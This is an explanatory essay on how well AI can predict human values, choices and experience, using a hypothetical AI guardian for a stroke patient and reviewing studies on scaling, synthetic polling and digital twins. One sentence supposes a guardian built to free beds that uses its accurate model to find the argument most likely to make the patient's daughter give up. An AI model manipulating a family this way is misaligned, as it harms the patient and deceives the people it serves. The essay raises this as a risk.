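# How Accurately an AI Can Model Human Values and Experience, and What Greater Capability Changes

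## What it takes to model another person's values and experience

An AI system that makes decisions on someone's behalf relies on a model of what that person wants and what their life is like for them. This model may be explicit or implicit in the system's parameters. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, usually describes the task as learning "human values", a phrase that covers several different tasks. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. In practice, a preference is often a record of which of two machine-written answers a rater picked. Such records are good evidence of what raters choose, weaker evidence of what they care about, and very little evidence of what it is like to be one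 of them.

Whether each of these errors shrinks as AI becomes more capable depends on the error. *Capability* means how well a system predicts, reasons and plans. It can come from more computation, more data or better reasoning, and an error that one of these reduces may remain despite the other two.

Hospitals face the same problem without any AI. Studies cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* found that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make a key medical decision when it is needed. A surrogate must then work out what to do. Most American courts apply the standard of substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is the right decision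 to carry out. English law uses a different standard. In a ruling that *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* discusses, Mr Justice Baker held that the decision must rest on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have decided, although the judge must consider the patient's wishes and values.

### One refusal, six questions

In a hypothetical case, a retired bus driver's kidneys were failing two years ago, and his doctor offered dialysis, in which a machine filters blood drawn through needles in the arm, usually three times a week. He refused. He told the doctor "no machines", and he told his daughter that he did not want to be a burden. He left no advance directive, a document stating ahead of time which treatments to give or withhold. Now a stroke has left him unable to speak or understand what people tell him, his kidneys have failed, and he will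 probably die within weeks unless he starts dialysis. An AI guardian has his medical record and twelve years of his messages, and it has the authority to consent to dialysis or refuse it.

That authority goes beyond current proposals. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a language model trained further on one patient's writings and records, a kind of "digital psychological twin". But they want human surrogates and clinicians to stay responsible for the decision. Giving the guardian the final decision removes the people who might catch its mistakes.

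The guardian's narrowest task is to predict what the driver would choose today if he could. This is behavioural prediction, which forecasts what a person will say or do without claiming to explain why. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately AI can do this. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were up to 70.6% accurate and did better than the participants' own partners. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues asked 15 people to train an AI agent as their proxy for future care. They found 86.7% agreement between person and agent, which is high, but the sample was very small.

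Unlike those participants, the driver cannot answer for himself, and Earp and colleagues explain why nobody can fully check a prediction about someone in his position. There may be no record of his view, and he may die before anyone can ask him. Even if he recovers, illness may have changed him so much that his answer no longer shows what he would have said before it.

A correct forecast of the driver's choice could still miss what he valued. The builders of a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that they got stuck on whether to train it to predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted there. Earp and colleagues favor following the patient's deeper values. They give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles prevented consent to intravenous drugs, and they argue that a surrogate should not withhold the drugs for that reason. If the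 driver refused dialysis out of the same fear, a guardian that predicted his choice perfectly would let him die, even though following his values might mean treating him. The checklist for decision-makers in England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also lists a person's past and present wishes and feelings separately from the beliefs and values likely to influence the decision.

Alignment researchers express this distinction with a reward function and a planner. A *reward function* R represents a person's values by assigning a number R(s, a) to each action a in each situation s, with higher numbers for actions the person values more. A *planner* p is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases, fears and slips. The behaviour is then p(R), which is all an observer sees. Suppose R₁ gives a low number to life on a machine and p₁ reasons soundly, while R₂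 gives a high number to extra years of life and p₂ lets panic about needles override it. Then p₁(R₁) and p₂(R₂) are the same act, a refusal. Much alignment work omits the planner. Smart and colleagues trace this omission to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer what people value from what they do.

The guardian also needs to understand the concepts the driver used to express his values. He did not want to be "a burden". He may have meant his daughter's money, the hours she would spend driving him to the clinic, or the shame of her watching a stranger wash him. The guardian learned the word from millions of other people's sentences. If its concept of a burden covers different cases from his, it can know that he cared about not being one and still apply that knowledge wrongly. "No machines" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not have included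 a fortnight of dialysis while his condition settled. Smart and colleagues borrow from anthropology a contrast between "thin" accounts of value, which treat values as quantities to calculate with, and "thick" ones, which describe them within the life and society they belong to. They classed 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick, but their annotators agreed with each other on this item only 53% of the time, so the split is rough.

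Philosophers call knowing what an experience is like for the person who has it *phenomenal knowledge*. A guardian could know a stroke patient's blood chemistry, his prognosis and the usual complaints of dialysis patients without knowing what months of dialysis would be like for him. The guardian could also know how patients rate such states. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* reports a study in which most seriously ill people judged needing a breathing tube, a feeding tube or care from others to be as bad as death or worse. But such ratings only record how bad people judge a state to be, and people may give the same rating to quite different experiences.

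In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), doctors sought permission to withhold resuscitation and other harsh treatments from a man who had spent months on a ventilator and had suffered a stroke. His family believed that he still enjoyed his life and would want it to continue. The UK Supreme Court held that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the individual patient's place, rather than ask what a reasonable patient would think, and that a treatment is not futile if it lets him resume a life he would consider worthwhile. The Court agreed, however, that by the time of the first appeal the man's condition had worsened so much that the treatments were no longer in his interests. The ruling depends on judges being able to imagine a patient's point of view, at least roughly. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric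 News, 2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to shape their recommendations.

The driver may also have refused on bad information. Perhaps he thought that dialysis meant living in a hospital, and nobody told him that some patients do it at home. In that case his values were his own and his reasoning was sound, but a false belief changed his choice. The guardian must therefore also estimate what he would want if he knew better. Philosophers speak of an ideal adviser, an imagined version of a person who is fully informed and reasons well, and whose wishes for the actual person define that person's good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition extends a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Under this proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

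The last question is whether the guardian cares about the patient. The definition of capability doesn't include a system's goals, so a capable guardian may not. If its designers built it to free hospital beds, it could use accurate answers about the patient's choice, values, concepts, experience and better-informed wishes to find the argument most likely to make his daughter give up.

### Kinds of limit

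The most obvious obstacle is too little data. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) considers Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and left no directive. If Alice had recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed on life support, her family could read the message and would not need an AI to predict her preferences. If she had never written anything relevant, a predictor would still produce an answer, but in effect it would be based on other people's patterns. If she had spent years repeating her church's teaching to her family and only recently confided her doubts to a friend, the predictor would tend to reproduce the church's teaching because it appears more often. Marchegiani counts as individual evidence only what expresses the patient's own beliefs and commitments. A more capable AI might infer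 more from indirect traces, though Marchegiani would regard the result as population statistics, and it could not recover a view the patient never expressed in any form. Existing records can also be wrong. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their files only 30.2% of the time.

Computing power can also be a limit, when the facts are available but working out what follows from them takes too long. More computing power removes this limit almost by definition, except where a system is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the example of weather, where detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. If an initial error δ grows as δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of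 growth, it becomes large enough to spoil the forecast, at size Δ, when t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the useful forecast by only about 6.9/λ. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but leave open how many. They also note that an observer can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its path, so a person's lasting attitudes might be easier to forecast than a decision made in a moment of panic.

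Some questions stay open no matter how much data we have. The driver's refusal is consistent with sound reasoning about a life he did not want, but also with panic about needles. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentifiable* when different answers fit all possible data equally well, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a person's reward function is unidentifiable without further assumptions. Greater capability does not by itself remove this limit, because choosing among the answers requires a *normative assumption* about what counts as a mistake or a true preference, and observation alone cannot provide one.

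An AI has never had a stroke or dreaded a needle, so it may lack the experience needed to model someone who has. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that objective description leaves out what a creature's experience is like from its own point of view. Greater capability would remove this limit if a system could infer what an experience is like from facts about brains and behaviour, but philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

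Finally, there may be no settled fact about what the patient would want. The driver refused dialysis when he could still talk and drive, and he may never have formed a view about dialysis after a stroke. If his views shifted over the years, someone has to decide which of them counts. *To Know or Not to Know* raises this problem for dementia, where a surrogate may have to choose between the early decision of a clearly competent patient and the latest one made before competence was lost. Roughly 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Research cited in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* suggests that people change their minds more often about treatments they never covered in a directive, and these are the people who most need a surrogate.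 A more capable AI could not discover an answer that does not exist, though it might help the guardian recognise that there is none.

### Two starting positions

Some people think a human mind is one more thing that a superior intelligence will learn to predict. Brains are physical systems, and Laplace wrote in 1814 that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature. The view doesn't depend on so strong a claim. Its defenders can point to how poorly human surrogates predict their own relatives' wishes, and to how fast AI has improved at tasks that once seemed to require human insight. Earp and colleagues see "no in-principle reason" to think the technical obstacles to their predictor are insurmountable. They also doubt that it needs to understand the patient. They argue that it is useful to know whether Grandpa wants treatment in a coma,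 even without knowing why he wants it.

The opposing view is that some knowledge of a mind is open only to minds like it. On this view, people understand one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, drawing on their own fears and attachments, which a system built differently lacks, however well it calculates. Others hold weaker versions. Weinstein, a surgeon, writes in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026) that AI can calculate the odds of an outcome but does not know the patient's goals, fears or idea of a good result. Earp and colleagues report an objection from Starke and Jox, who hold that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind the patient's preferences, and that this understanding comes from "rich relational and narrative experience of the person". Starke and Jox still helped build the Swiss resuscitation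 predictor, so someone can hold this view and expect useful forecasts from a machine.

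## Whether larger models predict human opinions and choices better

Predictions of behaviour are the easiest part of modelling a person to check, because researchers can compare them with what people went on to say or do. Chess is a good way to test whether systems that reason better also predict people better, because strong play is easy to define and websites store millions of human games.

By 2020, chess programs had been stronger than the best human players for over a decade. That year, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often these programs picked the move a human had made. Stockfish, which searches ahead for the best move, matched amateurs on roughly 33 to 41% of moves, depending on the player's rating. Leela, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, reached about 46% at best. The researchers then trained similar networks, called Maia, on millions of amateur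 games to predict the next move instead of to win. Maia reached about 52%, although Stockfish would beat it easily. Each network did best on players rated close to those in its training games, so it had learned the typical mistakes of that level. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker without giving it those mistakes. A successor, Maia-2 (2024), covers all levels with a single network.

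Maia's advantage came from being trained on human data to predict moves. It still failed to predict nearly half of them. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on another day.

Pre-training makes a language model more like Maia, a chess engine trained to predict human moves, than like Stockfish, which is built to win. The model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Developers then post-train it to give correct and helpful answers, which is closer to training it to win. Greater scale could therefore improve a model's predictions of people after pre-training, but help less or even make them worse after post-training.

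### Eighty-five models and three tests

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied the first stage using 85 models with the same architecture and the same source of web text. Each model was trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A fixed amount of computation can be used to train a larger network or to train on more text, so they looked for the best split at each amount. "More compute" in their results therefore means both more parameters and more text.

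They tested the models on three kinds of prediction:

- For opinions, they used the World Values Survey, an international poll. The model received a group's country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and type of settlement, and had to predict how the group's answers divided.
- For choices, they used Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments that Marcel Binz and colleagues transcribed into text. Many are "bandit" tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The model read the person's earlier picks and payoffs and had to predict the next pick.
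- For change over time, they used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has interviewed the same people since 1986. The model saw a person's earlier answers and had to predict the one given in 2019.

*Loss* measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a single choice, it is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A model that gave that choice a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. For a group's opinions, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the group that gave answer i and qᵢ is the share the model predicted. If a group splits evenly between two answers, a model that predicts an 80–20 split has a loss of 0.22, and one that predicts 90–10 has a loss of 0.51.

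A *scaling law* is a regular relationship between loss and the resources that went into a model. Ziems and colleagues write it as log L = α + β log C, where L is loss and C is compute. This is the same as L = A·C^β, with β negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. If β is −0.25, a tenfold increase reduces the loss to 56% of its previous value.

On all three tests, loss fell steadily as compute increased. The fitted lines accounted for 85% of the variation in loss on the World Values Survey (r² = 0.85), 97% on Psych-101 and 88% on Americans' Changing Lives. These models were not designed to predict people, but they improved at it as larger networks were trained on more web text. This supports the view that a general learning system can learn human behaviour as it learns other subjects.

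### Testing the extrapolations

The 85 models were too small to show whether a lower loss makes a model useful. Ziems and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on 35 existing base models (models without post-training) of up to 70 billion parameters. They found a link between loss and accuracy in these models and combined it with their scaling laws to estimate how much more compute certain improvements would need.

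| What the model predicts | Best result among the 35 models | Target | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in Myanmar | loss of 0.48 | loss near zero | 83 times |
| Choices in one learning task | 72% accuracy | 90% accuracy | about 40 times |
| Answers given in 2019 in Americans' Changing Lives | 65% accuracy | 70% accuracy | over 1,000 times |

The estimate for Myanmar is too optimistic. It comes from 10^(0.48/0.25) = 83, which treats the fitted slope of −0.25 as a drop of 0.25 in the loss for every tenfold increase in compute. On that straight line the loss would soon fall below zero, which is impossible. In the scaling law as Ziems and colleagues write it, −0.25 would be an exponent, so the loss would approach zero without ever reaching it. With 83 times the compute, it would fall from 0.48 to about 0.16. Reaching 0.05 would take roughly 8,500 times the compute.

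Even a perfect model of opinion in Myanmar would have a loss above zero, because the survey covers only a sample of the population. The study accepted groups with as few as 30 answers to a question. With 30 people and four possible answers, chance differences between the sample and the population add about 0.05 to the loss on average.

The shape of the curve matters less for the learning task, since 90% accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.2 instead of zero. But the estimate assumes that people are predictable enough for a model to reach 90% accuracy. If people in a given situation pick one option 80% of the time and nothing in the record shows when they will pick the other, no model can exceed 80% accuracy or get its loss below 0.50. A scaling law with no term for this randomness will predict improvements beyond those limits.

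Forecasts of people's lives improve so slowly with pre-training compute that Ziems and colleagues conclude more compute alone will not solve the problem. They also give an upper limit of 77% accuracy, which matches the value of their linear fit of accuracy against loss at zero loss. But a model with zero loss is certain of the right answer every time, so its accuracy would be 100%. The relationship therefore cannot stay linear down to zero loss, and 77% is not a real ceiling. There probably is a ceiling below 100%, because some people fell ill, moved or lost a spouse between 2011 and 2019 in ways that could not be predicted from their earlier answers.

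All three estimates also extend far beyond the controlled models, whose compute varies only a hundredfold. The best model on Americans' Changing Lives, Yi 1.5 34B, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, already about 7,000 times the largest budget in the fit. Ziems and colleagues defend such long extrapolations by citing earlier work that predicted a model's loss to within 0.2% from runs 300 times smaller, but they still advise reading their own figures as rough magnitudes.

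### Where scale did not help

On about a third of the Psych-101 tasks, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions. One task showed no improvement with compute, and on seven others lower loss was only weakly related to accuracy. The topic of the experiment did not explain the difference, since bandit tasks were among both those that scaled best and those that scaled worst. The four tasks that scaled best were all bandits in which each option's payoffs were stable and unrelated to the other options' payoffs. In the task that did not scale, the payoffs were correlated, so a person could learn about one option by trying another. People may generalise between options using rules of thumb that a model does not use.

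A large model might have failed on these tasks only because it had seen too few examples like them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 itself, then tested them on five tasks that had scaled badly and two that had scaled well. The larger fine-tuned models beat the smaller ones on both tasks that had scaled well, but on only one of the other five. That one was a bandit study of how people discount future rewards, whose participants were psychology students in Arizona. Ziems and colleagues infer that it had scaled badly because those students differed from the people in the training text, a mismatch that more data of the right kind can fix.

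On the other four tasks, larger models did not do significantly better even after fine-tuning. One was the bandit with correlated payoffs. Another tested choices between gambles, where aversion to risk leads people away from the option with the best average return. A third tested how people learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The fourth varied whether similar tasks called for similar strategies, and its results were so erratic that Ziems and colleagues attributed them to noise.

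Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, because the models had trained on other participants' choices in the same experiments. The models may have been learning efficient solutions where people use shortcuts. Or the choices may contain so much randomness that a small model already predicts them about as well as anything could. A person's attitude to risk, for example, can shift from one session to the next. A flat curve is consistent with either explanation, but a more capable system could overcome only the first problem.

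The curves are flat up to 8 billion parameters, but greater scale may still help. Across the larger existing models, those with better scores on general benchmarks predicted the correlated-payoff task better (r² = 0.36). Those models also differ in their training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about scale than the controlled one.

The more often the training text mentioned a country's cities, the more closely models' accuracy in predicting opinion there tracked their general ability. General benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation in how well the 35 models predicted Canadian opinion, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. In a billion-token sample of the web text used to train the 85 models, Ziems and colleagues found 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of large cities in Myanmar.

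In the controlled series, more compute steadily improved predictions of opinion in Myanmar, but among existing models general ability made little difference. A likely reason is that models in the controlled series are trained on more text about everything, including Myanmar, as their compute budget grows, whereas developers also raise benchmark scores with text about mathematics and programming. Opinion prediction tracked programming ability only weakly. Training data matters more than reasoning ability for predicting the opinions of people the web describes least.

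### Models that make people too rational

Ziems and colleagues left out post-trained models, which are the ones people use. Post-training rewards good answers, which people often don't give. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict how people would choose between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large record of real choices. The models predicted that people would pick the gamble with the better average payoff more often than they do. When the models inferred what someone wanted from a choice that person had made, their conclusions closely matched those of human judges, which suggests that people also assume others are more rational than they are.

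A model's knowledge can also make its simulations of people less realistic. *Synthetic respondents*, an online table of studies, lists a 2022 experiment in which Aher and colleagues used language models to replay classic studies of human behaviour. The models reproduced many of the original findings but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion" that is absent from real human data. When a model simulates a crowd of people guessing an obscure quantity, too many of the guesses are exactly right.

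In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), newer, larger and better-reasoning models were not reliably better at simulating people, and sometimes did worse. The paper turned 15 studies of real people into 30 tests, on which twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. One of the original studies, for example, found that people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which of their answers would be published, even though that control gave them no reason to be less cautious. Scores rose when the prompt told the simulated person to decide with limited attention and imperfect reasoning, which suggests that the models otherwise reasoned more carefully than people do.

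The scoring makes that evidence weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues base the scores for behaviour tests on the rate of a behaviour under one condition divided by its rate under the other. A simulation in which the condition makes no difference scores 50. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on a casual web page and 50% on a formal one, the score is only 54. Under the published formula, a score above 95 requires a rate more than 60 times higher under one condition than the other, an effect that few experiments on real people produce. The instruction to reason imperfectly raised some behaviour scores above 95, and those scores may reflect exaggerated behaviour rather than realistic behaviour. The attitude tests do not have this flaw because they compare simulated answers with the published averages.

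Training on human choices worked in chess, and Binz and colleagues applied the same method to psychology experiments in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on a dataset of human choices called Psych-101. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did. Critics replied that good predictions on these experiments did not make Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back hundreds of digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced some tasks' instructions with an order to choose option A, and Centaur still often predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that did not depend on understanding the task. This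 may not matter to someone who only wants forecasts for similar experiments, but a guardian has to predict choices in situations that no experiment has covered.

### Synthetic polls

In 2025, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues compared 45 models on a range of surveys and experiments. According to a summary by Ziems and colleagues, predictions improved steadily with size among smaller models, but the gains shrank among larger ones. Post-training also narrowed the range of answers, which made the simulated people too alike. Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered did not help.

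Pollsters noticed this narrowing early. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT came close to the average answers in a large American election survey, but its answers varied too little. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared real and synthetic answers and found that the model chose some options less than 1% of the time, although more than 5% of people had chosen them. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results, but independent researchers have found the same pattern.

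In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of whether AI-generated respondents could reproduce its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model that gives every member of a group the group's typical answer will make both errors, because it removes disagreement within the group and widens the gap between that group and others.

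In an earlier test by Verasight, different models missed the true figures for Donald Trump's approval and for party preference by between 4 and 23 percentage points, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups and as large as 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the low end of the 4-to-23-point range came from Trump's approval rating, a frequently asked and highly polarised question, and models did badly on less familiar questions.

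Language models do much better at predicting the results of experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Each experiment measured how much something, such as a persuasive message, changed people's answers. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, matching or beating human forecasters. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. Recht's *Frontiers in Making up People* (October 2026) described new work by Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the results of economics trials published that year with "surprising accuracy".

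This is partly because an effect is a difference between two groups. If a model overstates support for a policy by ten points both with and without the message, its prediction of the message's effect can still be exactly right. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size, since a model that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly. These results show that language models have learned a good deal about what moves people on average, but not that they can tell what share of people hold a view or who those people are.

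Elections fall in between, because a model can predict a result from past votes and the state of the economy without simulating voters well. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages from the same day for 14 Senate races in November 2026. The synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The gap is fairly small, and a better model might close it.

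Recht argues that forecasting an outcome differs from measuring opinion, however accurate the forecast. A forecaster may use any method that works, but a poll is supposed to record what people think now. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people about their views. The difference matters in practice when opinion changes, because a model can only infer a new view from the data it already has. If the model replaced surveys, there would be no new answers to show that it was wrong.

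Narrowing is the more immediate danger for a guardian making a medical decision. A model may correctly predict that most retired men with failing kidneys accept dialysis, and even what share refuse it, but be unable to tell which group its patient belongs to. Researchers have tried to solve this with digital twins of individual people, but *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study that found the twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

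## How far one individual can be predicted

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives data about one real person and has to answer as that person would. The guardian in the dialysis case would need something like this to say what the driver wants now. Getting better at predicting people in general does not guarantee a good twin. The data may leave out what sets this person apart or may not cover the situation the person faces, and the person's brain may amplify differences too small to measure.

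### Digital twins of 1,784 people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports the broadest test so far, comparing 1,784 Americans with their digital twins. The participants had earlier spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers created each twin by putting all of a person's answers into a model's prompt, then gave the person and the twin the same new questionnaires. The 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

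The researchers scored the twins in two ways. *Accuracy* is 1 − |h − t|/range, where h is the human's answer and t is the twin's, averaged over people. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. The *correlation* for an outcome shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

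| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Five hundred answers from a person improved accuracy by 0.014 over knowing nothing about them, and the improvement over demographics alone was not statistically significant. The full profiles helped more with ranking people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 and 3, and twins built from full profiles 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair's answers preserve the order of the two people. The correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

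These results come from GPT-4.1. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better, and neither did a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' profiles. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better.

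Another comparison suggests that the profiles limited accuracy more than the models did. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same profiles. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people to learn from, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A larger sample could raise that figure, because a method that has to work out from 650 people which of 500 answers matter will miss weak patterns. Still, the result suggests that two and a half hours of standard psychological tests capture little of what makes people differ on questions like these.

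### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' errors, and found five:

- **Insufficient individuation.** On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's.
- **Stereotyping.** On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers were on average 0.132 away from those of a twin built from demographics alone, and 0.252 away from those of its own human.
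- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted both other people and technology more than their humans did. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms, for example, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew too much and reasoned too well, as simulated people often do.

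Predictions that vary less than people's real answers are a defect only for some purposes. If the evidence about a person is weak, the best guess should stay close to the average. When a predictor correlates with the real answers at 0.2, the predictions that minimise squared error vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. A pollster who simulates a population needs to restore the missing variation, but adding it at random would make a guardian's best guesses about one patient worse.

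The twins sometimes reproduced published findings instead of the responses of the people they modeled. People often stick with the default option, and a well-known 2003 paper found this for organ donation. In the Columbia experiments, the human participants showed no default effect for organ donation but did show one for a green electricity plan. Their twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for electricity. An earlier study had found that reminding people about accuracy made them less inclined to share false headlines relative to true ones. The reminder had no such effect on the Columbia participants, who saw entertainment news, but it did on their twins.

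Experts were also poor at predicting what twins would do. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The effect among humans fell within the experts' margin of error in all five, but the effect among twins did so in only two. People who rely on a twin may therefore have little sense of when it is wrong.

### Interviews with a thousand people

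Twins did much better in a study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and a 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5.

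On the General Social Survey, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time. Simulations based on demographics were right 60.4% of the time, those based on interviews 69.4%, and those based on both interviews and other survey answers 72.8%. Participants matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time. The best simulations closed two-thirds of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and participants' 79.5% agreement with themselves.

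How consistently a person answers the same survey question is a useful benchmark for a model that predicts their answers, but a very good model of their settled views could exceed it. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

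The first version of the study became known for its score of 85%, the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' consistency. On the current figures, the interview simulations score 87%, and always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. Replacing GPT-4o with a far more capable model thus seems to have raised the score by about two points. The comparison is rough because the researchers have since removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, which probably made the test harder.

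### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study correlated a person's answers with the simulation's across many questions, whereas their own study compared many people on one question at a time. Nearly everyone cares more about family than about celebrity gossip, so a model that gave every person the same ratings would do well on the first measure. It would fail on the second because its ratings would not show who cares about family more than others do. In the personality test, simulations based on demographics alone reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the average score would produce.

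But the simulations of Park and colleagues did tell people apart, because they beat the most common answer by 13 points. They also reversed one of the Columbia distortions, because the combined simulations agreed more often with the person they modeled (73% of the time) than with a simulation that knew nothing about that person (64%).

The survey-based and interview-based simulations used evidence much more closely related to the questions than the Columbia study did. The survey-based simulations used a person's other answers to the same survey, and attitudes to related subjects tend to go together. In the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. In the Columbia study, a model had to predict someone's reaction to a luxury handbag or a hiring algorithm from personality scores and reasoning tests.

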